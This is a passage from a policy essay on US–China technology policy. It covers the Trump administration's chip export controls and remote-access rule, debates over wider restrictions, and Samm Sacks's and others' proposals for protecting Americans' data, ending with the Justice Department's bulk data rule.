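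At the end of 2024, Geoffrey Gertz predicted in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* that President Trump's team would use these tools at full force. The administration has been much less consistent than that. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December it approved the stronger H200. From January 2026 the government reviewed such sales case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), caps total shipments to China at half the volume of equivalent shipments to American users. Feith said in June that no H200s had reached China as of April, perhaps partly because Beijing did not want them.

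The administration had also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without replacing it. That seems to have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy chips that their parents could not. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued guidance stating that such sales needed a license.

Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in November 2026 to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other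 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the government considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

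Most of this raises the fence, meaning it tightens controls on technology that was already restricted. The rule extends Washington's existing chip controls to more countries and formally repeals the control on model weights. The yard, or the range of restricted technology, grew most under the Biden administration, which had promised to keep it small.

### The case for wider restrictions

Some critics thought even Biden's version was too timid. Oren Cass, who runs the think tank American Compass, argued for decoupling in the Brookings Institution's *Reactions to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Brookings speech*. De La Bruyère (2025) made a fuller case to a Senate committee in *Innovation in the Crosshairs*. Sacks sees economic ties as a source of American strength, but De La Bruyère thinks Beijing uses them as a weapon. She argues that foreign companies come to China for the market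 and cheap production, and over time train the competitors who replace them. Her example is Eli Lilly, which moved some of its research to Shanghai in the early 2000s. Other foreign drug companies followed, and some of their former employees founded Chinese rivals.

De La Bruyère therefore wants to protect the American market as well as American technology. She would deny federal contracts and tax credits to companies that conduct research, make products or store data in China. Her examples show that knowledge leaks through legal business, and export controls on a few items would not stop those leaks. But her proposal would penalize a very large number of companies, whether or not their work had military value, and she accepts that it would have short-term costs.

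Feith's proposals are closer to Sacks's approach. He says controls have worked best on "real chokepoints", and wants Congress to close the gaps in chip controls left by smuggling, cloud access and foreign sales of chipmaking machines. He cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If that is roughly right, better enforcement might achieve more than a longer list of controlled goods. Feith also answers the objection that controls push China to build its own industry. He argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so lifting chip controls would not make it stop trying.

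### How American AI debates use China

By 2026, Sacks was more concerned that people were using China to win unrelated arguments. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, she described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She wanted people to ask whose agendas the rivalry serves. The article gives several examples. Opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Anthropic cites the Chinese threat in calling for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

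Another example is the fight over data centers, where some industry allies suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition. Sacks told Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, that Chinese state media was probably just exploiting an existing division. She added that if everything becomes a China security issue, nothing is one, which is close to the maxim Gates used in 2010.

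A warning can be true even if the company giving it has an interest in it, and Feith's evidence on smuggling has to be judged separately. Sacks is also concerned about the effect in China. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

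## Protecting Americans' data from Beijing

Beijing can get Americans' personal data by stealing it or buying it, and Sacks worries most about the two in combination. The remedies she proposed to Congress were mainly rules for every company. Washington has instead written rules aimed at China and a few other countries.

### Stolen records and bought data

Sacks told the Senate in 2021 that, besides the stolen federal personnel records, Beijing presumably holds about 400 million travel records from the hotel group Marriott and credit data on about 145 million people from the credit reporting agency Equifax. Data brokers sell records of where someone went last week, which old files like these lack. Combining the old files with the brokers' records could help Chinese security services blackmail people in sensitive posts.

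The Justice Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), the text of the bulk data rule, gives examples of how easily such data can be bought. Journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a broker and used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials. *WIRED* tracked up to 189 phones and other devices inside a German air base that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons.

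Sacks distinguishes this intelligence risk from the commercial risk that Chinese companies with more varied data will take customers from American companies, mostly in third countries. Withholding data on American soldiers would do little to reduce the commercial risk. American companies also need foreign data to compete, and they may lose access to it if other governments copy Washington's restrictions.

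Sacks objects to comparing data with oil because many people can use the same data at once. That objection works best against the commercial fear. The same property makes the intelligence risk worse, because a spy agency can copy a file, keep it for years and combine it with data that does not exist yet. *A Framework for Assessing U.S. Data Policy Toward China* (2023), which Sacks wrote with Peter Swire, a privacy scholar at Georgia Tech, notes that American officials worry about this. It also lists dangers to Chinese dissidents abroad and to people who might fall for more convincing phishing emails. Few of those people have security clearances, so the security risk is probably wider than Sacks had suggested to Congress in February 2023.

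American companies in China pose a different problem, because the users at risk are Chinese and neither an American privacy law nor a ban on a Chinese app would do much to protect them. In a 2020 paper for Brookings, Sacks recalled that Yahoo once gave Chinese authorities emails that helped send a dissident to prison for ten years. Critics also fault Apple for keeping encryption keys for iCloud accounts in China.

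### The remedies

Sacks's first recommendation was always a federal privacy law that would limit what any company may collect, keep and share. She reasoned that nobody can sell or steal data that a company never had. The law would also spare Washington what she called a game of whack-a-mole against one Chinese app after another. In 2021 she expected Congress to move slowly, and asked for basic rules on data brokers in the meantime.

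For Chinese companies that handle Americans' data, the Brookings paper proposed an investigation built on three questions:

- What kind of data does the company get?
- How does it use the data, and how does it protect the people concerned?
- With whom does it share the data, and by what means?

If officials could not verify that Americans' interests were safe, they should bar that company from storing and sharing the data. This test may be no more permissive than a blanket ban, because investigators can inspect servers and contracts but cannot rule out a future secret demand from Chinese intelligence. If officials applied the third question strictly, they might exclude nearly every Chinese company that holds sensitive data.

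Sacks also accepted that some data should stay inside the United States, including some financial, location, health, genetic and children's data.

She wanted allies to agree on common rules for everything else. In 2020 she criticized Japan's proposal for "data free flow with trust" because it depended on cutting off China, and preferred a certification system open to any country that met the standard. By 2021 she was recommending that Washington build on the Japanese idea. Europe was a major obstacle. In 2020 the EU's highest court had struck down an important arrangement for sending personal data to America, finding that US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

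Finally, Sacks recommended that companies encrypt American data, because it will cross Chinese networks whatever Washington does. She also recommended federated learning, which trains AI systems while the raw data stays on people's own devices. Neither technique stops a company that holds readable data from selling it.

### TikTok under a new owner

Sacks repeatedly argued that making ByteDance sell TikTok's American business would not secure Americans' data. Sacks told the House in 2023 that even an American-owned TikTok could legally sell data to brokers, who could pass it to China's security services.

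That was correct under the law at the time, but officials also worried that Beijing might influence what TikTok's algorithm promotes or hides. Unlike broker rules, a new owner can address that concern.

Congress addressed both problems in a 2024 spending act, which restricted data brokers' sales to foreign adversaries and gave ByteDance a year to sell TikTok or face its removal from app stores, according to Biometric Update's *US DOJ may soon issue rule on foreign access to Americans’ PII*. After several extensions, a joint venture led by Oracle and other investors took over the American app in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

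The bulk data rule has since closed part of the gap Sacks described. The rule does not cover purely domestic deals, so TikTok may still sell data to an American broker, but the broker may not resell large amounts of sensitive data to China.

Sacks also warned in 2020 that a forced sale would legitimize China's policy for cloud services, under which a foreign provider takes a minority share in a partnership and a Chinese company runs the service. ByteDance is now in much the same position in America.

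### Four models for data policy

The 2023 framework by Sacks and Swire compares four approaches by their effects on the economy, national security and privacy.

| Model | What it does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Free Trade | Sets no limits on a country merely because it is authoritarian | Leaves spying and privacy risks open |
| Blocking Adversaries | Restricts data going to named countries | Invites retaliation and imitation |
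| Privacy Law | Protects personal data whoever handles it | Does not assess the danger from a particular state |
| Data Allies | Eases transfers among trusted countries and is stricter with adversaries | Someone must decide who qualifies |

The framework is most useful for showing the downsides of blocking. China's privacy law lets Beijing retaliate against countries that discriminate against China, and Beijing could use that power to stop American banks or cloud companies from handling Chinese citizens' data anywhere. Other governments might also cite American restrictions to justify their own, which would hurt American companies far from China.

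Sacks and Swire call a privacy law with targeted limits on data flows and brokers "worthy of consideration", but say they are not advocating a policy. They do not say how much trade to give up for security, so two readers could accept the framework and still disagree about a particular rule. They also admit that if the allies' limits on outsiders are strict enough, Data Allies becomes Blocking Adversaries.

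### Pottinger's case and the determined state

Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, made the case for blocking at the same Senate Judiciary Committee panel hearing as Sacks in September 2022. He complained that Washington had spent years arguing over privacy rules for American technology giants while largely ignoring a greater threat from Beijing. He cited a former counterintelligence chief's estimate that China had stolen all the personal data of 80% of American adults and most of the data of the rest.

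Pottinger wanted a "data denial strategy" in which the government would block more Chinese investment in companies with sensitive data, restrict sales of such data to buyers under Beijing's influence, and review all Chinese-controlled apps. He also supported a national privacy law as another layer of protection. He and Sacks therefore agreed on many of these measures and disagreed mainly about which should come first.

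The estimate he cited can support arguments both for and against denying Beijing access to Americans' data. If Beijing already has nearly everything, denying it access now would come rather late. But location and health data go out of date, and new data can make old stolen files more useful, so there is still something to protect.

Sacks's privacy law would not have protected the personnel records stolen earlier, because they belonged to a government agency and the law would cover companies. Limits on keeping old records might have made the Marriott theft smaller, although the company would still have needed to know who its guests were. Enforceable security standards could have helped at Equifax, which had failed to fix known weaknesses, but the attackers were skilled and had a state's resources.

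A law with strict limits on brokers would do more to curb open purchases of data. But the bill Sacks endorsed in 2023 allowed transfers to China by default and only required companies to disclose them in their privacy policies.

No law, including a ban on sales to China, will completely keep out a capable intelligence service. Governing's *What Are the Risks If Foreign Adversaries Obtain U.S. Data* quotes a reply to this objection from the debate around the 2022 hearing: "let's make them work for it." China would have to send an agent to a data center abroad, or use up valuable secret software flaws, to get what it can now buy. This is an equally good argument for Pottinger's restrictions and for Sacks's limits on collection.

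### The privacy bill and the retreat on trade

In 2022, a House committee approved the bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2. Sacks and Swire (2023), in *Assessing U.S. Data Policy Toward China*, cite that margin as a sign of bipartisan support. The full House never voted on the bill. A successor stalled in 2024, and the country still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

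American trade policy also moved away from Sacks's advice. In October 2023 the US Trade Representative withdrew support for proposals at the World Trade Organization that would have protected data flows and prohibited forced localization. The office said it wanted to leave room for unsettled domestic debates about regulating technology. In *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, Sacks, Luo and Webster (2024) point out that trade agreements already allow exceptions for national security, so Washington could have restricted data going to China without withdrawing its support.

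China had proposed loosening its own data export rules only a month earlier. Sacks and her co-authors saw a slight convergence, with Washington giving more weight to security and Beijing more to growth. The two countries' starting points remain very different. American law allows a data transfer unless a rule forbids it, and officials do not review each one.

The trade retreat has been partial. In a July 2025 trade framework with Washington, Indonesia agreed to give companies certainty that they could send personal data to the United States.

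### The bulk data rule

Before the February 2024 order behind the rule, Washington could deal with risky data transfers only case by case, mainly through reviews of foreign investments and telecommunications licenses. According to a Justice Department fact sheet, the final rule covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and applies to sensitive data on more than:

- 100 people, for human genomic data
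- 1,000 people or devices, for biometric identifiers or precise locations
- 10,000 people, for health or financial data
- 100,000 people, for certain identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers

The rule covers data on government personnel or sensitive government locations in any amount. It bans brokers' sales to the six countries and deals that give those countries access to bulk genomic data. Companies may still sign supplier, employment and certain investment agreements if they follow security requirements such as encryption. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

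The separate law on broker sales, in force since June 2024, has no minimum dataset size, as Lawfare explained before it passed. But Justin Sherman, a researcher who studies data brokers, told a Lawfare podcast that the law leaves out companies that collect data directly from their own customers. It may therefore not apply to an app that sells its users' data, even when it would apply to a broker selling the same data.

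### Sacks and Swire's objections

On the day the order was issued, Swire and Sacks (2024) warned in *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security* that the order might be ineffective and even counterproductive. The final rule, which came ten months later, addresses some of their objections better than others.

They feared that a buyer could divide a large purchase into many small ones, as money launderers do with deposits. The final rule makes this harder by adding up transfers over twelve months, though a buyer might still spread purchases across many sellers. They also worried that a company in a third country could buy the data and resell it to China. American sellers must now make foreign buyers promise not to do this, and must report suspected violations. The effectiveness of this promise depends on how well the seller can check that the buyer keeps it. Sherman (2025),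 in *Data Brokerage and the Third-Country National Security Problem*, argues that controls need to cover much more than direct sales to China.

The rule still leaves a gap for American front companies. It relies on emergency powers over foreign threats, so it generally does not cover a sale between two American companies, even if one is secretly buying for Beijing. The rule forbids deliberate evasion, but a broker may have no way to tell whom an ordinary-looking customer is buying for.

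Swire and Sacks also doubted that officials could define sensitive data well enough, since ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. A location record, for example, can show that a woman visited a reproductive clinic. The point is sound, although precise location is one of the categories the rule covers. It also fits poorly with Sacks's own 2020 proposal, which listed many of the same categories as data that might need to stay in the country.

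They worried more broadly that restrictions could weaken American security. If other countries respond by shutting out American technology companies, Chinese providers may take their place, and American agencies would lose lawful access to data the American companies hold. Whether other governments would shut them out is uncertain, but a rule limited to six countries gives them less of an excuse to do so than a general ban would.

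The Justice Department answered public comments similar to Swire and Sacks's arguments, though it did not name the two. It said the rule lets data cross borders freely except in commercial deals that pose an unacceptable security risk. It also said that privacy law protects individuals and their control over their own data, while security rules deal with harm to the whole country, which can result even when every individual has agreed to a sale. The department therefore refused to exempt sales made with people's consent, just as export controls do not let a company decide for itself whether to sell sensitive technology to an adversary.

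This is a strong answer to a consent-based privacy law, but a weaker one to Sacks, who mainly proposed limiting collection. The rule does not limit how much data American companies collect about Americans or trade among themselves, so hackers can still steal it. The department itself calls the two kinds of protection complementary. Sherman (2024), in *Biden’s Sensitive Data EO Takes an Important Step*, argued on practical grounds that the government should still address the easiest risks instead of waiting for Congress.

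The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Data Security* page. Until 8 July, the department was lenient with companies making good-faith efforts to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). Audit requirements followed in October. In *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program*, Proskauer calls the underlying order one of the few from the Biden years that the second Trump administration has made a priority, and expects the program to last.

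It is too early to say how much the rule has reduced sales. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, found that 33 brokers had told California regulators they sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in 2025, according to Lawfare. The term covers governments and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A California privacy law, the Delete Act, requires brokers to report these transfers. Some may have occurred before April or involved too little data to break the rule.
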